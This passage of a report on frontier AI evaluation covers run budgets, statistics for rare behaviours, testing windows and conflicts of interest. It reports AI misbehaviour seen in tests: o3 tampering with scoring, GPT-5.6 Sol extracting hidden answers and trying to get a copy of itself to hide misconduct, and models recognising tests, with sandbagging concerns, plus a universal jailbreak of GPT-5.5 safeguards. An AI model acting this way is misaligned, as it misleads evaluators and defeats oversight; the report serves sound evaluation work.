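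The 14 successful attempts together cost about $4,600, roughly 2 per cent of the money spent. Almost all the rest went on failures, including 172 attempts at 56 other problems that the model never solved. An evaluator that bases its budget on the cost of a typical success will run out of money long before it finds the rarer successes.

Further attempts also tend to bring smaller returns. In Epoch AI's earlier *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, the older model GPT-5 attempted a different set of mathematical problems 32 times. The share it had solved at least once grew more and more slowly and seemed likely to level off below 50 per cent.

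The Erdős run also exceeded its spending limit, because OpenAI hadn't yet published a price for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's harness calculated spending at the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the true prices were about twice as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the score by excluding a solution to problem 1 that had cost $405. At the true prices, the whole run must have cost about $36,000 to $38,000. Epoch AI's figure of roughly $20,000 seems to count each attempt only up to its limit.

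The correction couldn't remove every effect of the mistake, because the model could check its remaining budget and might have worked differently with the right figure. When it had actually spent $300, the display still showed about $140 left. ARC Prize had a similar problem with OpenAI's o3, and its post *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* records two revisions of the costs, each using another model's price. An evaluator testing an unreleased model should ask the developer for the expected price before setting a limit in dollars.

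The fixed-budget score is useful for comparing models, since they all faced the same limit after the correction, but it is a poor guide to what someone with more money could do. If these had been 68 attempts to break into computer networks, a report of "2 out of 68" would have understated the danger from an attacker with $220,000. Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them with proofs that OpenAI released that month.

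### How many runs an evaluator needs

An evaluator has to budget for enough runs to support its conclusion. The standard error measures how far the observed success rate is likely to stray from the true rate by chance. If a model succeeds in a proportion p of n independent runs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a success rate of 50 per cent, that is about 16 percentage points with 10 runs and 5 points with 100.

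The true rate usually lies within about two standard errors of the result. Five successes in 10 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 19 to 81 per cent, while 50 in 100 narrow the range to between 40 and 60. The number of runs needed for a given standard error is n = p(1 − p)/SE². If p is 0.5, a range of 5 points either way requires a standard error of about 2.5 points, and so 0.25/0.025², or 400 runs. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

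Comparing two models takes more runs, because both results are uncertain. If their true success rates are around 50 per cent and differ by 10 points, an evaluator needs roughly 390 runs of each model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

The standard error is uninformative when a behaviour never appears, because the formula then gives zero, which wrongly implies certainty. If the behaviour occurs in a proportion p of runs, the chance of n runs without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. An evaluator who never sees the behaviour in n runs can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that its true rate is below about 3/n.

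| Independent runs | Standard error at a 50 per cent success rate | Upper bound if the behaviour never appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | about 30 per cent (exactly, 26) |
| 100 | 5.0 points | about 3 per cent |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | about 0.3 per cent |

A hundred clean runs therefore can't rule out a behaviour that occurs once in 50. Many of the behaviours that worry evaluators are much rarer. For example, the six break-ins that Anthropic found in its test records were about one in every 23,500 runs. At that rate, an evaluator with 250 runs would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. For a 95 per cent chance, it would need about 70,000 runs, which would cost about $130,000 at Kapoor and colleagues' average of $1.84 a run, or $1.4 million at $20 a run.

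Even that calculation assumes the evaluator had recreated the right conditions. The break-ins depended on an unintended internet connection, so 70,000 runs in sealed environments would probably have shown nothing. The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often a behaviour occurs only under the conditions tested. The behaviour could be more common under other conditions, or when a model that behaves well because it recognises a test is no longer being tested. Evaluators looking for rare behaviour usually do better by searching for the conditions that provoke it than by repeating the same test thousands of times.

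These formulas also assume that runs are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose an evaluator runs a similar model 10 times on each of 10 tasks. If the model succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, hardly better than 10 independent runs would give. Running 100 different tasks once each would reduce it to 5 points.

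Repeating a task is still worth paying for when the evaluator wants to know whether a model can do one particular dangerous thing. To estimate how well the model does on similar tasks in general, the evaluator needs more tasks, which cost far more than extra runs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the governments in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to weigh the number of tasks and trials against their budget. It leaves open whether running a version of a test that uses less computing counts as good practice.

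### A worked budget

Suppose a nonprofit wants to measure how well a new model can break into computer networks. It plans 40 private tasks and 10 scored runs of each. The estimate below assumes all labour costs $100 an hour and each run costs $20. The figure of 30 hours per task comes from *TasteVal*, and the success rate for human attempts is close to METR's. The other numbers are invented for the example.

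| Part | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building tasks | 40 tasks at 30 hours each | $120,000 |
| Human comparison | 2 successes per task; 60 per cent of attempts succeed; 6 hours per attempt | $80,000 |
| Computing | 400 trial runs and 400 scored runs | $16,000 |
| Specialist staff | 3 people for three 40-hour weeks | $36,000 |
| Reading transcripts | 100 flagged runs, 2 reviewers, 1 hour each | $20,000 |
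| Security | Share of consultants, equipment and secure rooms | $30,000 |
| Total | | $302,000 |

Computing makes up only about 5 per cent of this total. If the model's results follow the pattern METR found for GPT-5, the evaluation will produce an estimate accurate to within about 13 points. Doubling the number of scored runs would add only $8,000 but would hardly improve the estimate. Doubling the number of tasks would reduce the margin of error to about 9 points but add more than $200,000.

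Testing the next model would cost less, at $102,000, because the evaluator could reuse the tasks and the human results. This assumes that the tasks had stayed secret and weren't all easy for the new model.

Longer tasks make computing a larger share of the total. At $300 a run, the limit in the Erdős test, computing would rise from $16,000 to $240,000 and the total to $526,000. Reusing the tasks would then save a much smaller share, because evaluating the next model would still cost $326,000, nearly three quarters of it for computing. An evaluator with $100,000 to spend would have to cut the number of runs or stop each one early, and either choice would make a false negative more likely.

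### Tests an evaluator can't run itself

Even an evaluator with money can't run some experiments. For example, OpenAI did the large-scale retraining of gpt-oss itself because few outside organisations have the infrastructure and expertise. OpenAI judged that experiments by outsiders probably wouldn't have revealed much about the worst case.

OpenAI therefore gave the reviewers records of its test runs and details of its retraining method, and collected their recommendations in a structured form. METR, one of the reviewers, published a summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's response in October 2025. This spared the reviewers the cost of running the experiments, but it left them dependent on how hard OpenAI had tried, since a weak attempt at retraining would have made the model look safer than it was. They examined the method and asked for improvements, but couldn't find out what a different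 team would have achieved.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible for experiments of that size, but some training experiments need less computing power. The tasks in *TasteVal* include training and adapting language models, yet each run uses at most 40 hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia processor. Testing a model on all eight tasks six times takes at most 1,920 processor hours, or $5,760 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. A small organisation could afford the processors, but it would also have to pay for the model being tested, which designs the experiments, and a second AI model, which writes the code.

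With more money, an evaluator could rent many more processors, but it would have more trouble finding people who had trained models on a large scale, since most of them work for the developers. The developer could lend its equipment and engineers and let the evaluator design the experiment. The evaluator would control the method but still rely on the developer's staff to run the experiment properly.

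OpenAI hopes to use methodology reviews in other cases where outsiders can't practically run the tests. When a developer says outsiders can't practically run a test, the evaluator should ask which resources are missing and whether the developer could supply them. A developer could easily provide a few thousand processor hours, for example.

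## Setting the length of the testing window

More money lets an evaluator hire more people and run more tests at the same time, but some steps have to happen in order. A team can't improve its harness until it has seen how the trial runs went, and it can't start the scored runs until it has chosen a harness. Time therefore limits an evaluation even when the budget is generous. The developer and the evaluator can set the length of the window by listing the steps, estimating how long each will take and working out what a shorter window would cut.

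### The steps of an evaluation

A test of what a model can do usually has seven steps:

1. Setup: the team connects its harness to the developer's system and confirms which version of the model it is testing.
2. Trial runs: the model attempts each task once, which exposes broken tasks and missing tools.
3. Elicitation: the team tries other prompts, tools and harness settings.
4. Full runs: the model makes its scored attempts with the chosen settings.
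5. Reading transcripts: people check whether the successes were genuine and whether the failures came from the model or the test.
6. Reruns: the team repairs the faulty tasks and runs them again.
7. Writing: the team analyses the results and drafts its report.

Before the window opens, the evaluator can build the tasks, collect the human results and rehearse the whole procedure on an older model. The evaluator can't prepare for behaviour it hasn't seen yet, such as a new way of cheating.

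Charnock and colleagues conclude that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, using simple prompts and existing tests. They usually have no time to design new tests, build a harness suited to the model or rerun tests that failed.

A longer window doesn't guarantee careful elicitation, though. In June 2025, METR published results for several DeepSeek and Qwen models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists these models as tested without the companies' involvement. No developer was holding METR to a release date, but it still spent only about one workday per model on elicitation, and it cautioned that a different harness might have brought out much more ability. A report should therefore give the time spent on elicitation as well as the length of the window.

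### A worked schedule

The nonprofit from the worked budget has 40 private hacking tasks and plans 400 trial runs and 400 scored runs. If each run lasts six hours and the developer's system allows 20 at once, the computing time in hours is the number of runs × 6 ÷ 20. Runs continue overnight, five people share the reading in eight-hour days, and the nonprofit keeps the weekends in reserve.

| Step | Work | Working days |
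|---|---|---|
| Setup | Connect the harness and confirm the version | 2 |
| Trial runs | 40 tasks × 1 run = 40 runs, taking 12 hours | 1 |
| Elicitation | 3 versions of the harness × 40 tasks × 3 runs = 360 runs, taking 108 hours | 5 |
| Full runs | 40 tasks × 10 runs = 400 runs, taking 120 hours | 5 |
| Reading transcripts | 100 flagged runs × 2 readers × 1 hour = 200 hours of work | 5, of which 2 overlap with the full runs |
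| Reruns | 10 faulty tasks × 10 runs = 100 runs, taking 30 hours | 2 |
| Writing | Analysis and draft report | 2 |
| Total | | 20 |

The plan just fits into 20 business days, which is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice. With less time, the team has to drop part of the plan.

| Window | Scored runs per task | What the team drops |
|---|---|---|
| 3 working days | 2 | Trial runs, elicitation, reruns and some of the reading |
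| 1 week (5 working days) | 4 | Elicitation, reruns and more than half of the reading |
| 3 weeks (15 working days) | 10 | Reruns and two of the three harness versions |
| 20 business days | 10 | Nothing in this plan |

With three days, the team rushes the setup into the first day, runs the tests for 24 hours and uses the third day to read the flagged runs and write the report. This schedule allows 80 scored runs. If a quarter of them are flagged, as in the full plan, two readings of each would take 40 hours, which is all the time five people have that day and leaves none for writing the report.

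With a week, the team can do a day of trial runs and two days of scored runs. It then has 160 runs and about 40 flagged transcripts. Reading those transcripts twice would take 80 hours, but the team still has only 40 hours for reading and writing combined. The extra runs make the score more precise, but the team checks a smaller share of the flagged transcripts.

Three weeks is enough for all ten scored runs and a full reading. But the team can try only one version of the harness beforehand and has no time to repair faulty tasks. It can exclude those tasks from the score or count them as failures, but counting them as failures makes the model look weaker than it is.

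Dropping elicitation is probably the most damaging of these cuts, because it can't be detected from the results. A low score caused by a poor harness looks just like the score of a weak model, whereas anyone can calculate the wide margin of error caused by too few runs.

If the developer allowed 80 parallel runs instead of 20, the schedule would shrink by less than a third, from 20 days to 14. The elicitation and the full runs would each take two days instead of five, and the reruns would take one day instead of two. The reading would still take five days, and only one of those days could now overlap with the runs.

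Developers do set such limits. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, OpenAI reported that outside evaluators of its model o3 had higher limits than ordinary customers but still had a cap. In OpenAI's own tests, o3 and the smaller o4-mini each made 16 attempts at each of more than 100 hacking challenges, according to the company's system card. If each attempt took six hours, an outside team limited to 20 parallel runs would need at least 480 hours, or 20 days of continuous running, to repeat that test with one model.

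### Long tasks and models that recognise tests

More computing power lets a team do more runs at once, but each run still takes as long. In the schedule above, the trial runs, elicitation, full runs and reruns have to follow one another. With six-hour runs and no limit on how many could go at once, those four steps would take at least 24 hours. Epoch AI allowed its models 72 hours of working time on each Erdős problem. If runs lasted that long, the four steps would take 12 days, not counting the time needed to read transcripts. A team with a three-day window couldn't finish even one 72-hour run, because setup would take up part of the window.

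An evaluator in that position can stop the runs early or leave out the longest tasks. Either choice removes the part of the test where a new model is most likely to differ from an older one.

Long runs also give a model more opportunities to cheat, and the evaluator has to decide what each case means. METR (2026) ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways:

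| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating runs left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. METR does not blame a short window for this, and more days alone would not have solved the problem. But METR believes the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. To measure that effect, an evaluator would have to rewrite the instructions and run the long tasks again, and a window planned around one set of runs doesn't leave time for that.

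Evaluation awareness can also force evaluators to repeat work. To find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, an evaluator can build two versions of a scenario, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and compare the model's behaviour in each. If the model recognises the realistic version as a test too, the evaluator has to make it more convincing and repeat the comparison. Nobody can know in advance how many rounds this will take.

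*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes work of this kind at the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers tested whether four models, including a pre-release version of Claude, would sabotage safety research in simulated scenarios where they worked as research assistants inside an AI company. They separately examined how well the models could tell an evaluation from real use.

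An evaluator can reuse existing scenarios with a new model, but if the model recognises them, the team has little to report. In September 2025, Apollo Research raised the concern that evaluation awareness might explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception, according to Charnock and colleagues. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test the model.

### The record of testing windows

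Published figures for the length of testing windows measure different things. Some give the time from first access to the model's release, others the time from first access to the evaluator's report, and others the time spent working. An evaluator that gets a model seven days before release may have to report its findings after four days.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* is the most convenient record. Its author, miclchen, compiled it with Claude and spot-checked the entries, so it is a secondary source, though it quotes the system cards and evaluators' reports. It covers only releases with a published figure, which may not be typical. The table draws mainly on that record, with additions from evaluators and press reports. A dash means these sources give no specific limit for that evaluation.

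| Model and release | Who tested | Time | What the evaluator could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI and outside experts | Six months, by the Financial Times's account | – |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's own staff | About one week, by press accounts | – |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red teamers | About 2.5 months before release | – |
| o1-preview and o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 6 and 12 days | Put a confident upper limit on the models' abilities |
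| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Test the final version; it had an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | Try more than simple harnesses; reliably detect sandbagging |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo and UK AISI | Less than a week | Apollo: tell good behaviour from evaluation awareness |
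| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one week | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | Less than 12 days | Give a formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | – |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AISI | Not stated | Verify the final safeguards |

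Internal and external testing need separate entries, as the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-4o show. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release, but the length of their access is not on record. For GPT-4o, the Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's staff had squeezed their safety tests into about a week. Outside red teamers, however, had been working on snapshots of the model since early March, ten weeks before its release. Both accounts can be true, because the outsiders were working with unfinished versions, while the staff's week was for the tests meant to inform the release decision.

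METR's work on the o1 models is an early example of an evaluator running out of time during elicitation. It received o1-mini on 28 August 2024 and o1-preview on 3 September, and stopped testing on 9 September. METR found that neither model exceeded the best public model it had tested, but it couldn't confidently put an upper limit on their abilities, because small changes to the harness had raised scores substantially and many remaining failures looked fixable.

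On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate its models. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some evaluators had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one current tester called the change reckless. OpenAI responded that it still put safety first, used automated tools and tested "near final" models.

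OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini five days later. The system card gives the length of METR's work on them as 15 days, while METR and The Decoder, a technology news site, give it as three weeks. The two figures would agree if OpenAI was counting working days. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI reported that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had was more than two weeks. That doesn't contradict the Financial Times, because it doesn't show how short the shortest window was or how much time OpenAI's own staff had.

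METR considered its time to test o3 short. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, it said that it had tried only simple harnesses and that more elicitation could probably raise the scores. On a task that asked o3 to speed up a computation, METR caught it tampering with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. METR saw no sign of deliberate sandbagging in the model's outputs, but warned that sandbagging wouldn't necessarily show there.

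METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results 22 days later, on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, 20 business days after METR first got access. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, METR had only ten days between receiving its first checkpoint and sharing preliminary findings.

In these cases, testing windows have lengthened as well as shortened. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week to three weeks between September 2024 and August 2025, then fell again. The UK AI Security Institute had eight days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, less than three months later.

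Apollo received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, 12 days after the first checkpoint, and Apollo has indicated that its testing window was shorter than that. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo's preliminary tests found no serious misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it would learn little about the model's real intentions without substantial new experiments. It expected these to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment.

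Withholding the preliminary result was probably the most useful thing Apollo could have done. If Apollo had published that result alone, many readers would have taken it as evidence that the model was safe. But Apollo gave up little except a mention in the system card, and a government institute or an evaluator with a paying client might find it harder to withhold a result. An access agreement could make this easier by allowing the evaluator to report "not enough time to assess" as a finding.

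### The version tested and the version released

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026 despite its hacking abilities. The UK AI Security Institute judged it the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. It could also complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests from ordinary users and reserved the riskier abilities for people it had vetted.

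The institute also tested the safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of requests. This took six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI changed the safeguards in response, then reported that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. The institute could not properly test the final version, so it could not confirm that the repair worked.

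A short window can therefore be inadequate even when the evaluator finds a serious fault. The institute's finding led to a repair, after which its results no longer described the product. Its work doesn't show how long the released safeguards would have withstood the same experts. OpenAI's confirmation covers the jailbreaks that its testers already knew about, but an attacker who studies the new safeguards may find a different one.

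Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe to release. He concedes that the repaired safeguards may have been sound and that OpenAI also monitors users and bans suspicious accounts. The case shows that OpenAI released a very capable model without waiting for the evaluator that had just broken its safeguards to test them again, but it doesn't show that the model was dangerous.

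The gap matters less for a test of ability. If a helpful-only version can break into a network, changing the filters won't remove that ability, so the finding still applies to the released model as long as the underlying model is the same. The gap matters more when the developer continues training. METR tested earlier checkpoints of GPT-4.5 and o3, and SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. Further training could have made any of these models more capable or changed how they behave.

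An agreement can reserve days for a retest. Suppose the developer must have the release version ready a week before launch, and three experts then spend five eight-hour days attacking it. That would be 120 hours of work, 20 times the effort behind the original jailbreak. If the experts failed to break the safeguards, that would not prove them secure, but it would be much better evidence than a developer's assurance. If they broke them again, the developer would have to choose between delaying the launch and releasing a model with a known fault.

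The agreement should also set the testing window to start at the evaluator's first successful run on the correct version, not when the developer sends the login details. Otherwise a fault in the developer's system uses up the evaluator's time.

### The costs of a longer window

OpenAI's answer to the Financial Times is partly persuasive. Software can launch runs, mark answers and flag suspicious transcripts much faster than people can, and a team that has already automated its tests needs less time than one starting from nothing. In the worked schedule, though, computing and reading take most of the days. Automation can reduce the reading, but it doesn't shorten a six-hour run, and someone still has to think of a better harness when the model fails.

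Developers in a competitive market have little time to spare. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Claude Opus 4.5. A testing window of 20 business days (28 calendar days) that began after all other work on the model was finished would have taken up 38 per cent of that interval. The three working days that the UK AI Security Institute received came to about 4 per cent. Charnock and colleagues point out that a longer window also takes up more of the developer's staff time.

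The real delay should usually be shorter, because evaluators can work while the developer prepares the launch. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 began four weeks before the release, and OpenAI could continue its own preparations in the meantime. If testing takes longer than the launch preparations, a developer that wants thorough outside testing has to accept some delay. A competitor that skips the tests gains an advantage, which is a much better argument for requiring a common minimum of all developers than for letting each developer choose.

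Delaying a release can also reduce safety. OpenAI argued in its GPT-5.6 system card that the model was better at finding and repairing security flaws than at exploiting them. In passages quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-5.6*, the company says that wide access would let defenders strengthen their systems before attackers catch up. If so, a month's delay would leave those systems exposed for another month. The argument depends on OpenAI's own judgement that defenders benefit more than attackers, which an outside evaluator would need time to check.

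Another objection is that a developer often keeps changing a model until shortly before its release. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator who starts 20 business days earlier may finish with a careful report on a version that nobody will use. Customers may learn more about what they are getting from a shallower, three-day test of the final version.

An evaluator can reduce this problem by splitting the window. It can do the slow work, including the elicitation and the long tasks, on an early checkpoint, then repeat a small part of the test on the final version. In the worked example, two runs of each of the 40 tasks would take 24 hours. If the model succeeded about half the time, a change of less than roughly 12 percentage points from the earlier score would be hard to distinguish from chance. A larger change would mean that neither side could rely on the earlier results.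 The second test should use the same harness, since a different one could change the score by itself.

A staged release also provides more time for testing. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 as a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government had requested this, and OpenAI planned a general release in the following weeks. OpenAI kept testing the safeguards during the preview. It later called the whole process its "most extensive evaluation period yet", but nobody can compare it with earlier windows without knowing how many days each outside evaluator had.

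A preview for trusted partners gives evaluators time with a model much closer to the final product, and lets the developer start earning money and learning from customers. But the partners get a model whose testing isn't finished, so the approach suits dangers that depend on wide access, such as misuse by criminals. It does little about a model that might cause harm without a malicious user, since a trusted partner could trigger the harm as easily as anyone else.

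### Why METR wants more than testing before release

METR has repeatedly argued that even a well-run test before release is not enough, including in a January 2025 post titled "AI models can be dangerous before public deployment". A developer's staff may use a new model for months before customers see it, and a thief could steal it during that time. An evaluation timed to the launch comes too late to prevent harm from that internal use or theft. The Hugging Face attack, which began in a test, is a clear example of harm before release.

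After its work on o3, METR said that testing abilities before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", TechCrunch reported. According to OpenAI's system card for o3, METR reasoned that outsiders can offer only limited assurances if they just test a model's abilities after training is complete. They could offer more if they also tested the model during development, checked for sandbagging and allowed for the gap between the abilities they elicited and those the model had.

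When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI told it about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed such open misconduct, because the same monitoring would probably catch something worse. But if a later model misbehaved much less, METR would not know whether training had made it more honest or better at avoiding detection. To find out, an evaluator needs to examine the developer's internal systems, including how the company trained the model and how it responded to each incident, because running more tasks on the finished model can't settle the question.

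For this reason, METR has also begun longer assessments that don't depend on a launch date. It ran one set in February and March 2026 and another between August and October. Its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 appeared on 12 March, five weeks after the model's release. METR had time to review two versions of that report, and received the second on 3 March (METR, 2026). No evaluator could have done that in the three working days the UK AI Security Institute had. The review came too late to affect the release, but Anthropic could still use it to change how it monitored the model and how it handled the next one.

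METR hasn't concluded that testing before release should be shorter, though a developer might use its argument to justify that, on the grounds that such testing can't settle the most important questions. METR published another pre-release evaluation, of Claude Opus 5.5, in September 2026. Outsiders can still test before public release whether a model can break into a network or whether its safeguards withstand an expert attack, and more days make the answer more reliable. An evaluator with only three days should choose one such question, answer it properly, and list in its report the questions it had to leave out.

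## Recognising how conflicts of interest distort results

Every evaluation involves choices that the evidence can't settle, such as which questions to drop when time runs short. People with a stake in the result can make these choices in their own favour, often without noticing, and still publish a report in which every sentence is true.

### How a stake can change a result

Conflicts of interest can first distort results when a developer chooses its own evaluator. Competent evaluators differ in how much evidence they require before they call a model dangerous. A developer that has read their past reports can hire a lenient one, which then reaches its own conclusion without any pressure from the developer.

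The developer and the evaluator agree on what the evaluation will test. Suppose a model can't attack a company network by itself but halves the time a competent criminal needs to do it. If the developer and evaluator agree to test only whether the model can complete an attack unaided, the answer will be no, and nobody will measure how much it helps criminals.

The developer also chooses which version of the model to supply. In April 2025, Meta entered a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. The ranking's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human judges (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They then added the version that people could download. In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer would instead gain from supplying a version weaker than the final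 product, such as an early checkpoint.

A developer can also run a test many times and report only the result it likes. This is misleading when the developer wants a behaviour to look rare. Suppose a developer tests ten checkpoints 100 times each, and every checkpoint has a 5 per cent chance of misbehaving in any run. Each checkpoint then has about a 4 per cent chance of misbehaving no more than once, and the chance that at least one of the ten will do so is 1 − 0.963¹⁰, or about 31 per cent. If one does, the developer can truthfully report that it misbehaved in at most 1 per cent of runs. Reporting the best of many attempts is reasonable when the aim is to find the most a model can do, because an attacker can try repeatedly too, as long as the report gives the number of attempts.

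A conflict of interest can also affect the wording, as when an evaluator changes "can do this" to "showed early signs of this". This is hard to police because careful scientists also hedge. Finally, the developer or the evaluator can leave an unwelcome result unpublished.

When the developer sets the terms of evaluations, the published reports taken together can be biased even if every evaluator was honest.

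| Route | Trace in the report | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly evaluator | No reason given for the choice; a critical evaluator is missing from the next system card | Few organisations have the skills, or the previous one was busy |
| Narrow question | The conclusion covers more than the tasks did, or the scope leaves out an obvious danger | The team had no time for more |
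| Convenient version | No checkpoint name or date, and no account of how it differs from the released model | Training continued during the test |
| Best of many | One score, with no number of versions, runs or attempts | The team tested only once |
| Softened wording | A summary milder than the figures, with words such as "limited" left undefined | The sample was too small for a stronger claim |
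| Unpublished result | The developer names a tester but gives no findings; often no trace at all | The work is unfinished, or the details would help an attacker |
| Fear of losing access | Usually none in a single report; one evaluator's reports may grow milder over the years | The models improved |
| Social and career ties | No statement of the evaluators' former employers or shareholdings | Nobody asked for one |

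Since each trace has an innocent explanation, a reader who finds one should ask the evaluator or the developer about it before assuming bias.

### Fear of losing access, and ties with developers' staff

The hope of being invited back can influence an evaluator even if the developer never mentions it. The evaluator may leave out a test that is likely to offend the developer, or give way too easily when the developer objects to a draft, without feeling dishonest at the time.

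Personal ties can have a similar effect. Kalkar and colleagues write that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors. They cite research that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and employees of the leading companies. An evaluator may have friends on the developer's team, hope to work there or own shares from an earlier job. Such ties are hard to avoid because the developers have trained many of the people qualified to do the work.

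Shared assumptions may distort results more than friendship does. Two groups who learned the same methods and worry about the same dangers will tend to overlook the same things, and a declaration of interests wouldn't reveal this. Kalkar and colleagues compare the problem with forensic science, where experts' expectations can influence what they notice and which evidence they pursue, even when they don't intend to mislead. Their paper documents the ties among AI evaluators but doesn't measure how much those ties change results.

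A conflict of interest can also favour alarming results. A nonprofit whose donors fear an AI catastrophe may find it easier to raise money after a frightening report, and a company that sells protection against AI attacks may gain customers. Readers should look for the same signs of distortion in these reports, including wording stronger than the figures support.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. It kept the problems unpublished so that developers couldn't train their models on them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 25 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's part in funding the benchmark became public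 only with that announcement. Epoch AI had added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, which four earlier versions had not mentioned.

Many of the mathematicians still didn't know. A post on the online forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to this the following month. Epoch AI had told contributors to keep the problems out of emails and shared online documents to prevent leaks, but had not told most of them that an AI company would receive the problems.

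Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and all the solutions except those to 50 problems, which Epoch AI was preparing as a holdout set to keep back for independent testing. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

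Unlike its competitors, OpenAI therefore had the answers when it announced its score. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had promised orally not to train models on the material. But a developer can benefit from the answers without training on them. As several commenters on the post pointed out, it can test many experimental versions against the problems and keep the changes that raise the score. Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote that he believed the 25 per cent score was genuine, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had done its own test.

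None of this shows that OpenAI misused the problems. The clearest harm was to the contributors, some of whom might have refused to take part had they known of OpenAI's involvement, and to readers who thought no developer had seen the FrontierMath problems.

An Epoch AI representative replied to the post, "We made a mistake in not being more transparent". The contract had barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, so OpenAI controlled when the public learned of its involvement. The representative wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. In a longer statement, Epoch AI said it had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement, but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. It also said it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but had not done so systematically.

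Epoch AI promised that in future it would disclose sponsorship and access to data from the outset, and tell contributors before they start work. The other remedy was the holdout set, which could expose a gross exaggeration but is too small to detect a modest one. A model that can solve 25 per cent of such problems will usually score between about 13 and 37 per cent on a set of 50.

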